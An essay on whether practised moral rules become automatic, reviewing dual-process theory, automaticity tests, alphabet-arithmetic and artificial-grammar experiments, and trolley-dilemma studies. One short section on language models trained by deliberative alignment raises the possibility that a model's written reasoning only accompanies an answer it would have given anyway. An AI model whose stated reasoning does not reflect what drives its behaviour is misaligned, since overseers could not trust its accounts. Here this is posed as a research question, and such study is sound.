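# Whether Deliberate Rule-Following Becomes Automatic: Evidence from Human Moral Psychology

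## What it means for a rule to become automatic

A new cashier learns on her first morning that she should count change aloud. For a few days she has to remember to do it, and sometimes she scoops up the coins before she recalls the rule and starts over. Some months later she counts aloud at every sale while thinking about something else, and if a colleague asked her to list the shop's rules, she might leave that one out.

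Nobody doubts that typing or playing the piano can become automatic with practice, but it is less clear whether following a moral rule can. Someone learning to treat job applicants alike, or to hear both sides of a quarrel before judging it, may at first have to reason from the rule to the case. With time, they may come to do what the rule requires without thinking about it. They may instead have to reason every time, or their reasoning may never affect what they do and only justify it afterwards.

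### Intuition and deliberation

In her first week, the cashier relies on deliberation, which is slow, effortful, step-by-step thinking. It uses working memory, the small mental store that holds a phone number while a person dials it. An intuition is a judgment a person reaches quickly, without being aware of the steps that led to it. In his Nobel lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman (2002) described intuitions as "thoughts and preferences that come to mind quickly and without much reflection".

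A dual-process account divides thinking into these two kinds and says how they interact. One list from 2004 included 23 such accounts. In the best-known version, Kahneman used the label System 1 for operations that are fast, effortless, associative and hard to control, and System 2 for those that are slower, serial, effortful and deliberately controlled. The psychologists Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich had both used such labels but later dropped them because "system" suggests two separate mechanisms in the brain. *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) refers instead to two types of process. On this account, an intuition comes first and serves as the default answer, which the person may then deliberate about and replace. People who are confident in their first answer spend less time rethinking it, even on tasks where confidence is unrelated to accuracy.

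Evans and Stanovich count among the intuitive processes reflex-like modules and emotional reactions, and also rules that people have practised until they run automatically. So their account already has a place for the experienced cashier. It does not tell anyone how often moral rules end up there, or after how much practice. (Proceduralization, the change by which practice turns a stated rule into a direct link from situation to response, is the usual name for how she got there.)

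Some of the better evidence for two kinds of process comes from arguments in which logic and believability conflict. From "no addictive things are inexpensive" and "some cigarettes are inexpensive" it does not follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes, though that conclusion is true. In three experiments, participants accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions but only 56% of valid arguments with unbelievable ones. Other experimenters hurried their participants, or gave them something to hold in memory while they judged. Evans and Stanovich report that logical accuracy then fell while the influence of belief grew. If the task had only become harder, people should have guessed more, and both logic and belief should have had less influence. The results therefore indicate that a process requiring time and working memory had been limiting the influence of belief.

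The main objection to dual-process accounts is that the features they assign to each type of process do not reliably occur together. A response can be quick and still take attention, or start without a decision and still be easy to stop. Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Insidious Number Two*, argue that nobody has shown that awareness, efficiency, intention and control correlate with one another, and that psychologists should drop the two-type scheme.

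Evans and Stanovich had already conceded much of this. They defined an intuitive process as one that runs on its own once triggered, and a deliberate process as one that needs working memory, which lets a person reason about a hypothetical situation without confusing it with the real one. Speed and the other features, they argued, only tend to accompany these two. Earlier critics had pointed out that six either-or features allow 64 combinations, of which a strict two-type theory would permit only two. Evans and Stanovich replied that no theory in psychology could pass such a test. Melnikoff and Bargh objected that a defining feature that correlates with nothing else yields no predictions, and they collected passages in which defenders of the scheme still listed "fast" and "autonomous" side by side.

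Defenders of the distinction do make predictions, though, for instance about time pressure and memory load, so the case for abandoning it looks overstated. The case against inferring one feature of a process from another is much stronger, and here the two camps mostly agree. Evans and Stanovich themselves call it a fallacy to take speed as proof of intuition, since people can also deliberate quickly and carelessly. They also call it a fallacy to assume that intuition produces errors and deliberation produces right answers. Sherman and Klein (2023) conclude that researchers need to test case by case which features a process has.

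### Four features and how to test for them

John Bargh, who co-wrote that attack, had long before divided automaticity into awareness, intention, efficiency and control in *The four horsemen of automaticity* (1994). A response can be automatic in that the person is unaware of what causes it, does not intend it, needs little attention for it, or cannot readily stop it. Other psychologists add speed. For a rule like the cashier's, awareness matters least, since she can hear herself counting. The word "automatic" is most useful for a response that is fast, needs little attention, starts without a decision and is hard to stop, as long as one remembers that a response may have only some of these features. Moors (2015), in a review of the field titled *Automaticity*, advises researchers always to say which features they mean.

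Efficiency is the easiest feature of automaticity to test. The experimenter gives people a second task, such as remembering a string of digits, and checks whether they can still give the response. A cashier who still counts correctly while a colleague tells her a long story needs little attention for counting. Time limits are used in a similar way, but they measure speed rather than efficiency. Moors reviews evidence that extra attention can make up for a shortage of time, so a response given within a deadline may still have taken a good deal of effort.

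Lack of intention is harder to establish. On Moors's analysis, a person does something intentionally when she has the goal of doing it and that goal causes her to do it. To show that a response is unintentional, an experimenter has to remove the goal. The usual method is surprise measurement, in which the experimenter records the response when people have no reason to produce it and do not know that anyone is looking for it. If the cashier counts aloud while handing coins to her nephew at home, following the shop's rule is probably not her goal. But she may have some other reason for counting, and a surprise test cannot exclude every goal a person might have.

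Experimenters can study awareness by flashing a stimulus too briefly for anyone to see, or by asking people afterwards what influenced them. John Darley and Bibb Latané asked participants in their 1968 experiments on bystanders, in which people were less likely to help when others were present. The participants knew about the others but said that it had made no difference to them. This fits Moors's point that a person can be aware of what goes into a process and what comes out, but unaware of the step between. The cashier, for example, sees the coins and hears her own voice but may not notice the rule connecting them.

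The remaining feature is control, which can be tested by asking someone to suppress the behavior. For example, a cashier who counts change aloud without deciding to could be told to hand it over in silence. She may be able to do so, in which case her counting is automatic in that it starts without a decision, but still controlled in that she can stop it.

Even if each of the four features is treated as simply present or absent, they can combine in sixteen ways, and efficiency and speed come in degrees. Very little behaviour has all four at full strength. In a chapter for the *Handbook of Social Psychology*, Wegner and Bargh reviewed their field's classic experiments with the four features in mind and found that each experiment had typically disabled one or two forms of control temporarily. Participants still controlled many other things, such as their facial expressions and how foolish they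 looked to others. A claim that a moral rule "has become automatic" should therefore specify which of the four features the rule has been shown to have.

### Three things that training can leave behind

Suppose the shop teaches its cashiers both the rule and the reason for it, which is that a customer who hears the count can catch a mistake before leaving. One possible result of this training is automatic rule-following, which means doing what the rule requires without consulting it. The experienced cashier in the opening example follows the rule this way.

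A change in behaviour may not mean that a rule has become automatic, because the person may have learned to overrule an old impulse that is as strong as ever. The philosopher Hanno Sauer has argued that moral judgments are educated intuitions, meaning intuitions shaped by the person's own earlier reasoning. Alexander (2017), in *Moral Judgments as Educated Intuitions*, a review of Sauer's book of the same name, objects that the studies behind this claim may only show people setting their intuitions aside. People who have measured the two lines of the Müller-Lyer illusion know that they are equal, but one still looks longer. A cashier might likewise feel the pull to drop the coins in a heap at every sale and resist it every time. Giving the person a second task to do at the same time would help to distinguish resisting an impulse from no longer having it, since resisting takes attention.

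Training can also produce a habit of deliberating, in which a person automatically stops in a certain kind of situation and then thinks deliberately. *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2015), from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), summarises programmes that tried to get young men in Chicago to slow down in high-stakes situations. The researchers behind the programmes describe this as reducing automaticity. But if the training works, the pause itself presumably has to be automatic, since somebody in the middle of a confrontation is unlikely to remember a lesson about pausing.

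Another possibility is that training makes people better at justifying what they would have done anyway. Post hoc reasoning justifies a judgment after it is made, without having caused it. People readily reason this way about a card puzzle. Four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and participants must say which to turn over to check the rule that a card with an A has a 3 on its back. About one person in ten gives the correct answer, A and 7. Most pick A alone or A and 3, apparently because the rule mentions those. When they explain their choice, they appeal to the logic of the task, and Evans and Stanovich know of no participant who ever gave the real bias as the reason for a wrong answer. The puzzle has no moral content and nobody had trained the participants to argue, but it does show that a fluent, sincere reason is weak evidence about what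 produced a choice.

Training people to follow a rule can have different effects that look the same on an ordinary day. Suppose three cashiers have been trained to count change aloud. Ana now does it automatically. Ben has acquired the habit of stopping at the drawer to consider what each customer needs, and he nearly always decides that he should count. Carla is talkative and counted aloud long before the training, but she learned from it an excellent explanation of why cashiers should.

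A rush of customers would identify Ben, because his deliberation needs working memory and he will start to skip it or slow down, but it would not separate Ana from Carla. An unusual case helps a little more. Suppose a customer is buying a present in front of the person it is for, and would rather not have sums of money said aloud. Ana has probably counted to "seventeen" before she notices. Ben stops, thinks, and hands the coins over quietly. Carla does whatever she would have done without the training, and has a reason ready. To find out that the training did not affect Carla's counting, the shop would need to know how she behaved beforehand, or how similar cashiers behave without the training. Interviewing the three would be the worst method, because Carla would make the best impression.

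### Judgment and conduct

Counting change is a behavior, but much of moral psychology studies what people say about right and wrong. A moral judgment is a verdict on an act, one's own or someone else's, while moral conduct is what a person does when the situation arises. A cashier may sincerely judge that keeping a customer's overpayment is theft but still keep the money.

People's moral judgments and their conduct can differ widely, as Stanley Milgram's obedience research shows. An experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks of rising voltage. As Wegner and Bargh recount, Milgram also described the procedure to 100 psychiatrists, students and middle-class adults and asked what they themselves would do. All of them said they would stop before 300 volts, most of them much earlier. Very few of the actual participants had disobeyed by then. The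 comparison is imperfect because the forecasts came from different people than the behaviour did, and predicting one's own conduct is not quite the same as judging what is right. But the gap is too large for either difference to explain it away. Wegner and Bargh add that obedience falls when people have time beforehand to think about what they will be doing, so deliberation can affect conduct, at least when it comes early enough.

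Tests of automaticity also work better on judgments than on conduct, because researchers can easily time people's answers about invented cases or give them a second task while they answer. To learn whether somebody repays a loan or hits a classmate, researchers have to rely on records and observation, often over months. Such data can show that training changed what people do, but seldom whether the new behaviour needed thought.

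### Why the question arises for language models

Developers train some language models, the systems behind chatbots, to reason from written principles. One method, deliberative alignment, trains a model to recall its specification (a document that states how the model should behave) and reason from it in writing before answering. The same model may also have to answer without writing out any reasoning. If it refuses a dangerous request only after writing out why it should, its good behaviour depends on a step that may be missing. If it refuses either way, the training may have produced something like Ana's counting. The written reasoning may also resemble Carla's explanation, accompanying an answer the model would have given anyway. As with the cashiers, we cannot tell which of these is true by watching a model behave well while it reasons in writing.

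## Practising a taught rule: alphabet arithmetic and an artificial language

The clearest evidence that a stated rule can become automatic comes from rules that have nothing to do with morality. In the laboratory, psychologists can invent a rule, teach it in a few minutes, count every repetition and time every answer, whereas nobody has a comparable record of a cashier practising honesty.

These experiments leave little doubt that people who start by working through a rule step by step can end up answering almost at once. Psychologists disagree about what practice changes. John Anderson argued that it merges the steps until the situation triggers the action directly. Gordon Logan argued that people stop using the rule because they remember the answers. The difference matters when someone who has practised a moral rule on familiar cases meets an unfamiliar one.

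### Building the rule into the action

Anderson proposed in 1982 that learning a skill means moving from declarative knowledge (being able to state what to do) to procedural knowledge (being able to do it). He adopted three stages from earlier work by Paul Fitts: a slow and error-prone beginning, a transition, and a fast final stage with few mistakes. Taatgen and Lee (2003), in *Production Compilation*, summarise Anderson's account and illustrate a later version of it with a simulated air traffic control task. One small part of that task shows how a rule moves through Anderson's stages.

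A trainee has to land planes that appear on a computer screen. Her instructions contain two facts. To land a plane she must look at an area called Hold Level 1, and Hold Level 1 is at the bottom left of the screen. She also has some general procedures that would serve for any task:

- If there is a task to do, recall the next instruction for it.
- If the instruction is to look somewhere, recall where that place is.
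- If the location has come to mind, move the eyes there.

On her first day she uses these procedures to interpret the instructions. Each time a plane is due, she has to recall two facts in turn, and she makes a mistake if she forgets either one. She also has to keep them in mind while she acts on them. DeKeyser and Criado (2013) explain in *Automatization, Skill Acquisition and Practice in Second Language Acquisition* that this is why following a stated rule can put such a heavy load on working memory.

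With practice, steps that keep following one another merge into one, which Anderson called composition. The trainee now recalls the instruction, recalls the location and moves her eyes in a single step. The facts also become part of the step, so she no longer has to recall them. Anderson called this change proceduralization, though the word usually refers to the whole change from stated rule to direct response. The new procedure is to look to the bottom left if there is a plane to land. The trainee could forget that the area has a name and still look in the right place.

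Anderson added a last stage, tuning, in which a procedure gets stronger and faster with use. People can also broaden it by dropping a condition or narrow it by adding one. Suppose the trainee lands a DC-10 on the short runway once and then sends every DC-10 there. Her procedure is too broad, because a DC-10 may use the short runway only under some weather and runway conditions. She may add the missing condition after a few penalties.

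Anderson later gave up this version of the theory. He thought the evidence for it was too thin, and his computer models sometimes learned procedures that sent them into endless loops or made them stop too early. Taatgen and Anderson developed a replacement in which two successive steps merge at a time, and the merged step can include at most one act of recall. Someone who often adds 1, 2 and 3 will eventually respond "6" in one step, but she will never learn a one-step procedure that works for any three numbers. The older theory allowed such a procedure, though people cannot add that way.

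The change affects how widely a practised rule applies. The procedure for landing planes works for planes the trainee has never seen, because it contains no facts about any particular plane, but the procedure for 1, 2 and 3 works for only one sum. Both come from the same kind of learning, so we can't assume that a compiled rule is general.

### Remembering the answer

Logan (1988), in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, used the way children learn to add as his model. A child first works out 4 + 3 by counting upward, which is slow but reliable. After enough sums, she remembers that the answer is 7. This doesn't require her to count any faster, and she can still count if she wants to.

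Logan assumed that paying attention to something is enough to store a memory of it, and that paying attention to it again is enough to retrieve what was stored. He also assumed that each encounter leaves a separate memory, which he called an instance, so someone who has solved the same problem ten times has ten instances of it. When the problem comes up again, the instances and the counting rule race to produce an answer, and the first to finish determines the response. Counting gets no faster, but the more instances there are, the sooner the quickest of them tends to arrive.

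Because adults already know their sums, Logan used alphabet arithmetic to test this on them. Participants judged whether equations such as A + 2 = C were true (this one is, because C comes two letters after A). People typically begin by counting through the alphabet, and each extra letter adds 400 to 500 milliseconds (ms) to their response time.

### The practice curve

In nearly every task that improves with practice, from rolling cigars to proving theorems in geometry, people speed up a great deal at first and then less and less. Psychologists usually describe this with a power function:

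RT = a + b·N^(−c)

RT is the response time and N is the number of times the person has practised. The constant a is the time that remains however much the person practises, such as the time it takes to see the problem and press a key. The constant b is the time that practice can remove, and c is the rate of learning.

Logan showed that his race model produces this curve. Suppose a person has N memories of a problem, and each takes a random time to come to mind, independently of the others. If S(t) is the chance that any given memory has not come to mind by time t, the chance that none of them has is S(t)^N. For example, if a single memory has an 80% chance of not coming to mind within half a second, the chance that none of ten memories comes to mind in that time is only 11%.

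To get from there to the formula, one needs a shape for S. Logan used the Weibull distribution, which can take the typical form of response times, with a sharp start and a long tail of slow answers:

S(t) = exp(−(t/m)^k)

Here m sets the scale and k the shape. Raising this to the power N gives exp(−N·(t/m)^k), which is the same distribution with m replaced by m·N^(−1/k). Adding memories therefore shrinks the whole distribution, including its average, by the factor N^(−1/k). If b is the average time of a single retrieval and c is 1/k, adding the fixed time a gives the practice curve, a + b·N^(−c). A broad class of other starting distributions gives roughly the same curve, because the fastest of N random times drawn from any of them tends towards a Weibull distribution as N grows.

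With the made-up values a = 500 ms, b = 2,000 ms and c = 0.5, the first answer takes 2,500 ms, the fourth 1,500, the sixteenth 1,000 and the sixty-fourth 750. Practice therefore shortens the answer time by 1,000 ms over the first three repetitions, but by only 250 ms over the last forty-eight.

With practice, people soon retrieve most answers from memory before they finish counting. In the simplest case, where a single retrieval takes as long as counting on average and both times follow an exponential distribution, counting finishes before any of n memories is retrieved with probability 1/(n + 1). This happens half the time after one solved problem and a tenth of the time after nine.

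Logan's participants practised 80 equations 72 times each over 12 sessions. The power function fitted their times reasonably well, with an exponent c between about 0.24 and 0.33. For true equations with +2, his fitted curve falls from about 2.4 seconds to about 0.9. The theory also requires the standard deviation of the times to shrink with the same exponent as the average, because the whole distribution contracts together. The standard deviation roughly followed this pattern, about which other theories of the time had made no prediction.

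The equations with +5 did not fit. After about 24 presentations people suddenly began improving faster, and several said they had started to memorise these equations on purpose because they were the hardest. Logan, who had tried the task himself, remembered G + 5 = L by his initials. He interpreted the sudden improvement as a second move to memory, from a clumsy way of remembering to a better one. That seems reasonable, but he added it to the theory after seeing the data.

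The thirteenth session, when the same people worked with the half of the alphabet they had not practised, matters more for the dispute with Anderson. Their times rose sharply, and once again each letter they had to count added about 400 ms. If 12 sessions had improved their general procedure for adding numbers to letters, the improvement should have shown on K as well as on A. They also had not learned to count in twos and then in fours, as one might expect if composition had merged the steps.

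In another experiment, Logan had some participants alternate between two questions about the same strings of letters: whether each was a word and whether it was pronounceable. Those who began by judging whether the strings were words gained less from repetition than people who always made that judgment. Yet they could estimate just as accurately how often they had seen each string. So they had stored the encounters, but encounters that called for different responses helped them less. A person who applies a rule on some days and ignores it on others may likewise gain less from practice.

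Logan's account also complicates the second-task test of efficiency. He pointed out that experimenters tend to choose a second task that interferes with the original calculation. If people no longer calculate after practice, such a task would have little effect on them, but one that interfered with remembering might still slow them down.

### How much practice it takes

In *Automatizing Alphabet Arithmetic*, Logan and Klapp (1991) found that people who learned six alphabet facts by heart in a single session reached the same degree of automaticity as people who practised 40 facts over 12 sessions. When they varied the number of facts between 6, 12 and 18, the speed of learning depended on how often each fact had come up, not on the number of facts. Whether people learned by solving the equations or by memorising them also made little difference.

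People can quickly learn by heart that A + 2 = C without understanding the rule, and their answers become as automatic as those of people who spent weeks counting through the alphabet. If Logan is right, both groups have automatised a set of answers that happen to agree with the rule, rather than the rule itself.

Rickard (1997), in *Bending the Power Law*, used an invented three-step arithmetic operation. To solve 4 # 17, participants subtracted 4 from 17 to get 13, added 1 to get 14, and added that to 17 to get 31. By about the 60th exposure to each problem, they had switched entirely from calculating the answer to recalling it. Their learning was highly specific to the problems they had practised, as Logan would expect.

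Rickard disagreed with Logan that calculation and recall race each other. On his theory, a person either calculates or recalls on a given occasion and cannot complete both at once. He found that the power function fitted the times for calculated answers and for recalled answers separately, but not the times for all answers together. Mixing two strategies would produce this result. If calculating takes four seconds and recalling takes one, and the share of recalled answers climbs from 10% to 90%, the average drops from 3.7 seconds to 1.3 during the changeover, even if neither strategy gets faster. A power function would instead fall most steeply at the start. Rickard saw a similar bend in Logan's data, most clearly for +4 and +5.

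This matters for moral reasoning because a recalled answer is an intuition in the sense used so far, and an educated one if the person once worked it out herself. If Rickard is right, she does not work it out again when she recalls it. Her explanation ("I took 4 from 17, then added 1…") would describe how she first reached the answer, possibly weeks ago, and would be a post hoc account of today's response. Because she did once reason that way, it would be a better reason than one she invented on the spot, though nobody could tell the difference from the explanation alone.

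### Whether people stop counting

Logan and Klapp had inferred the move to memory largely from the time each additional letter added to the response, which fell from 486 ms in the first session to 45 ms in the twelfth. Nobody recites the alphabet that fast, even silently, so their eight participants could no longer be counting.

Thevenot, Dewi and colleagues (2020), in *Scrutinizing Patterns of Solution Times in Alphabet-arithmetic Tasks*, objected that the +5 equations had distorted this figure. People answered these faster than the +4 equations, apparently because they had deliberately memorised the +5 ones, and this flattened the average slope. The researchers repeated the experiment with 19 students over 25 sessions, presenting each problem 300 times, and calculated the slope with and without the +5 equations.

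| Added time per letter | Session 1 | Session 12 | Session 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 8 people, all problems | 486 ms | 45 ms | |
| Original 8 people, without +5 | | about 125 ms | |
| 19 students, all problems | 472 ms | 163 ms | 108 ms |
| 19 students, without +5 | 536 ms | 286 ms | 217 ms |

Silent recitation takes roughly 115 to 125 ms per letter, so with the +5 problems excluded, the students were slow enough to have still been counting at the end of practice. Of the 19 students, six never showed a drop in solution time for the largest number, six showed a lasting drop, and seven showed one that came and went. In a second experiment with numbers up to 6, the drop moved from +5 to +6, as expected if people choose the most tedious problems to memorise. Thevenot and colleagues conclude that practice mostly made counting faster, and that only a minority of students replaced it with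 memory, for a few problems.

They are right that 45 ms was weak evidence, but their own slopes do not settle the matter either. A student who counted at 430 ms per letter half the time and remembered the answer the other half would have an average slope of about 215 ms, almost exactly what they found after 25 sessions. They allow for such mixtures and concede that counting at this speed is not yet automatic, though they suggest it might become so after years of practice.

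Later work has cast doubt on another supposed sign of the change. In a 1999 study, Jane Zbrodoff reasoned that people who count can stop early when a false answer comes before the true one. With A + 4 = C, they reach C after two steps and can already say no. This speed advantage disappeared with training, which she took as evidence that people had stopped counting. Dewi, Bagnoud and Thevenot (2021), in *Automatization through Practice*, trained 19 adults and found no such early stopping to begin with. They argue that people can often see at a glance that C is too close to A, so the quick rejections in Zbrodoff's study need not have involved counting, and their disappearance does not show that people stopped counting.

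The poor transfer to new letters is harder to explain if people had learned to count faster. Faster counting should help with any part of the alphabet, but Logan and Klapp's participants had to start almost from scratch. They may have become faster only at running through the ten letters they practised. Thevenot's group proposes to test transfer again without the memorised problems, which would help clarify this. For now, the case for memory looks stronger for Rickard's operation, where people stopped calculating completely, than for alphabet arithmetic, where many seem to keep counting after hundreds of repetitions.

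Researchers still disagree about how adults solve even sums as simple as 3 + 2. Each additional unit in such a sum adds only about 20 ms to the time adults take, which most researchers have taken as a sign that they remember the answer. Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory*, defend the alternative that adults count, so fast that they do not notice. Decades of work on these sums have not settled whether adults remember the answer or use a very quick procedure, so it will be difficult to settle the same question about somebody who returns a lost wallet without hesitating.

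### Grammar rules in an invented language

Alphabet arithmetic is an odd model for most rules, since it repeats the same few problems. Grammar is closer to ordinary life because a speaker has to apply the same rule to different words and sentences. The linguist Robert DeKeyser therefore taught people a small artificial language called Autopractan and followed them over two months.

*Beyond Explicit Rule Learning* (DeKeyser, 1997) reports an experiment in which 61 learners studied 32 words and four rules of morphosyntax, which covers the forms of words and how they combine into sentences. DeKeyser taught the rules explicitly. The learners had to pass tests on the grammar and vocabulary before they began to practise, so they started practice with the declarative knowledge already in place. This is unusual in language research, and it makes the experiment a good test of Anderson's sequence.

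For the next eight weeks they practised on a computer. In comprehension practice they read a sentence and chose the picture that matched it, and in production practice they saw a picture and typed the sentence for it. Everyone learned the same four rules and did the same amount of each kind of practice, but which rules they practised by comprehension and which by production depended on their group. DeKeyser could then test people on a rule in the direction they had not practised.

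Errors and response times both fell steeply between the first two sessions and then more and more slowly, following the same kind of power curve that psychologists find for other skills. In *Research timeline*, a survey of four decades of work on automatization in second languages, Suzuki, Maie and Hui (2025) treat this as evidence that grammar follows the general pattern of skill learning. The pattern suggests that people can begin with a rule they can state and end up applying it quickly. But the curve alone does not favour Anderson's theory over Logan's, since both predict it.

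The weak transfer between comprehension and production is more informative. Learners did better on a rule in the direction they had practised, though they knew the rule equally well for both, at least in the sense that they could have stated it. If practice had only made that knowledge quicker to use, someone who had practised a rule by reading should have been about as fluent when typing.

Anderson's theory can explain this, because his procedures run in one direction. A procedure such as "if the picture shows this, type that ending" doesn't help someone who sees the ending and has to find the picture. Logan's theory can explain it too, since a memory of choosing a picture contains no typed sentence. On either account, the learners had automated one way of using the rule. If moral rules work the same way, years of practice at judging whether other people are being fair may do little to help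 someone act fairly under pressure, even when the same principle applies to both. This is a guess, because nobody has run DeKeyser's design with a moral rule.

Falling response times also don't show whether people are doing something new or doing the same thing faster. A beginner may translate from her first language, rearrange the words and then apply the grammar, and with practice do all of this in 500 ms instead of 900. In 1993, Norman and Sidney Segalowitz proposed distinguishing this kind of speed-up from automatization by dividing the standard deviation of a person's response times by their average. The ratio stays the same if every step speeds up by the same proportion, but it falls if a step whose duration varies a lot drops out, because the response times become more regular.

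Suzuki and colleagues explain that the measure may be useful only in the laboratory, where people with no prior knowledge train on a limited set of material. Elsewhere, learners are still learning new content while they get faster, so the ratio may be misleading. The measure also fits poorly with Logan's theory, in which memories race to be retrieved. As memories accumulate, the average retrieval time and its standard deviation shrink together, so a person who has stopped using the rule and keeps adding memories could show an unchanged ratio.

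### Whether explicit knowledge becomes implicit

Language researchers also disagree about what happens to a learner's knowledge of a stated rule. They call knowledge explicit if a person is aware of it, and implicit if she uses it without awareness, as most native speakers use the grammar of their first language. In the 1980s, Stephen Krashen distinguished consciously "learning" a language from "acquiring" it through exposure, and denied that the first could turn into the second. Others hold that explicit knowledge becomes implicit with enough practice. An intermediate view is that explicit knowledge does not itself become implicit, but knowing a rule helps a learner notice patterns in what she hears and reads, and implicit knowledge then grows from those encounters.

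Some findings fit the idea that explicit rules help learners without becoming automatic. In a 1997 experiment that Suzuki and colleagues describe, Peter Robinson found that learners whose attention he directed to grammatical form acquired more accurate knowledge than those who met the same structures incidentally. The result does not establish whether their explicit knowledge later became automatic. Nan Jiang found in 2004 that native English speakers slowed down at errors such as "cabinets was", but advanced second-language readers did not, though they did slow down at some other errors. These second-language readers could presumably have explained what was wrong with "cabinets was", so knowing the rule and using English for a long time had apparently not been enough to make the rule automatic.

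Suzuki and his co-authors say that practising a taught rule usually produces automatized explicit knowledge. A person can use this knowledge quickly and still recall the rule, though using it may take some effort. In everyday conversation it serves the same function as implicit knowledge, and brain imaging suggests that fluent speakers draw on both. This makes the conversion view hard to test, because speed is the easiest thing to measure and people can use both kinds of knowledge quickly.

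The answer matters less for moral conduct than the length of the dispute might suggest. A cashier who counts change aloud without consulting the rule follows it automatically, whether or not she could recite it. It could matter more whether a practised rule still takes some attention. If it does, she may fail to follow it when she is tired, frightened or in a hurry, which is when it matters most that she does.

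### What happens in a new case

The plainest difference between the two mechanisms is that a compiled rule should extend to any case that meets its conditions, while stored instances should help only with cases the person has met before. Suppose the cashier takes a job abroad and has to give change in coins she has never handled. If practice has compiled her rule into "when handing over change, count aloud", she should count aloud from the first customer. If she relies on stored instances of particular sums in familiar coins, nothing comes to mind and she has to remember the rule again.

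On this test, the laboratory results mostly support learning from instances. Practice on one half of the alphabet helped little with the other, and Rickard's participants gained speed mainly on the problems they had practised. But in Logan's own data, people judging whether strings of letters were words became slightly faster even at strings they had not seen before, though far less than at repeated ones. Logan thought that people probably learn in both ways, and that Anderson's theory would suit tasks in which they acquire general procedures.

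Whether a case is new also depends on how the person sees it. Someone who has to decide whether a trout is a fish may store the event as one more fish or as her first trout. If she stores it as a fish, the memory could help her with a salmon. The cashier may likewise have stored hundreds of occasions simply as "giving change". Logan raised this possibility to explain experiments in which practice did carry over to new members of a category, and admitted that his theory had no proper treatment of similarity. How the person sees a case may be the main issue for moral rules. A person who has learned to treat job applicants alike will get little help from that practice when choosing whom to invite to dinner, unless she notices that the two situations have something in common.

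The two mechanisms also fail in different ways. People slowed down in the thirteenth session of alphabet arithmetic, but they could still use the counting rule. Someone whose moral habits rest on remembered instances should likewise have to stop and think in an unfamiliar situation, which does little harm if she has time and still remembers the rule. Someone using a compiled rule gets no such warning, because the rule applies wherever its conditions hold, even in cases its author never considered, such as the short runway in bad weather or the present whose price the customer wanted to keep quiet.

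## Moral dilemmas answered quickly and slowly

Psychologists who study moral judgment seldom know how often participants have thought about a moral principle before an experiment, whereas Logan knew exactly how many times each of his had solved A + 2 = C. But they can control how much participants think during it, by hurrying them, giving them a second task or asking them the same question twice. Most of these psychologists have used hypothetical emergencies in which someone can save several lives by killing one person.

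### The switch and the footbridge

In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. Most people say this is acceptable. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push someone off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people say this is wrong, although it also means killing one person to save five.

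The psychologist Joshua Greene explains the difference with a dual-process account of moral judgment. In *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, Greene (2009) argues that something about pushing a person to his death triggers an automatic negative emotion. Working out that five lives outweigh one takes deliberation, and in the footbridge case the emotion usually overrides that reasoning. Diverting a trolley triggers little or no such emotion, so people decide by counting lives. Greene calls the refusal to push "characteristically deontological", after the view that some acts are wrong whatever their benefits. He calls the cost-benefit answer, a willingness to sacrifice one person to save five, "characteristically utilitarian", after the view that the best act is the one with the best consequences.

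If Greene is right, people already follow the rule against harming others without thinking, but have to deliberate each time they apply a rule such as "save the greater number". Evidence for one of these claims need not support the other, because refusals to harm someone could come from emotion even if people can give cost-benefit answers without deliberating.

### Brain scans and a misleading average

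Greene and his colleagues first tested the account with a brain scanner in 2001. Scanner data are too noisy to compare just two dilemmas, so they wrote one set that resembled the footbridge case and another that resembled the switch case. They called a dilemma "personal" if the action would seriously injure a particular person or group and did not merely deflect an existing threat. Greene later described this definition as a guess that the team expected to replace.

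Personal dilemmas produced more activity in brain areas that researchers then associated with emotion, and impersonal ones in areas associated with working memory. In *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of the whole account, Quinlan and Cohen (2025) point out that this compares two kinds of dilemma rather than two kinds of answer. Greene's team did compare answers in 2004, and found that in difficult personal dilemmas, a part of the prefrontal cortex associated with cognitive control was more active when people approved of the harm. But that region is active in many other tasks, so its activity is weak evidence of any particular kind of thinking. In the same experiment, activity in an area associated with emotion also predicted approval, and the team conceded that one could not simply match cost-benefit answers with cognition and refusals with emotion.

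Patients with brain damage provide better evidence for the emotional half of the account. A 2007 study tested only six people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which helps produce emotional reactions. They gave about five times as many cost-benefit answers as healthy people. The result suggests that emotion normally holds people back from approving the harm, but it doesn't show that approval takes deliberation, since the patients may have approved without much thought.

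Greene at first relied on response times for the other half of the account. In 2001, participants took longer to approve of a personal harm than to reject it, as one would expect if they had to deliberate to overcome an emotion. McGuire and three co-authors later reanalyzed the same data dilemma by dilemma. In some dilemmas there was no good reason for the harm, and nearly everyone rejected it quickly, with fewer than 5% of participants approving.

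A made-up example shows how this could mislead. Suppose that people take six seconds to answer a hard dilemma, whether they approve or refuse, and three seconds to refuse in an easy one. If half of all refusals come from easy dilemmas, the average refusal takes 4.5 seconds and the average approval takes six, even though approving takes no longer than refusing in the hard dilemmas. When McGuire's team removed the easy dilemmas from the real data, the difference in response times disappeared. Greene accepted that the response times did not support his theory.

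### Adding a second task

By then, Greene and his colleagues had run a better test, which they published in 2008. In it, 82 students read difficult personal dilemmas that appeared on a screen letter by letter. In half of the experiment, digits also moved across the screen, and the students had to press a key whenever they saw a 5. Scientific American's *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* explains that if cost-benefit answers come from a controlled process and the digits interfere with it, people should give those answers more slowly and less often.

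When their deliberation was interfered with, participants took about three quarters of a second longer to give cost-benefit answers, but gave them just as often. Refusals took no longer than before. The cost-benefit answer therefore seems to draw on attention in a way that the refusal does not, which supports Greene's view. It is less clear that people reach this answer only by deliberating, because the interference should then have prevented at least some of them from reaching it. They may have completed the same reasoning a little later, or they may already have had the answer and used the extra time to check it or to overcome their reluctance to give it.

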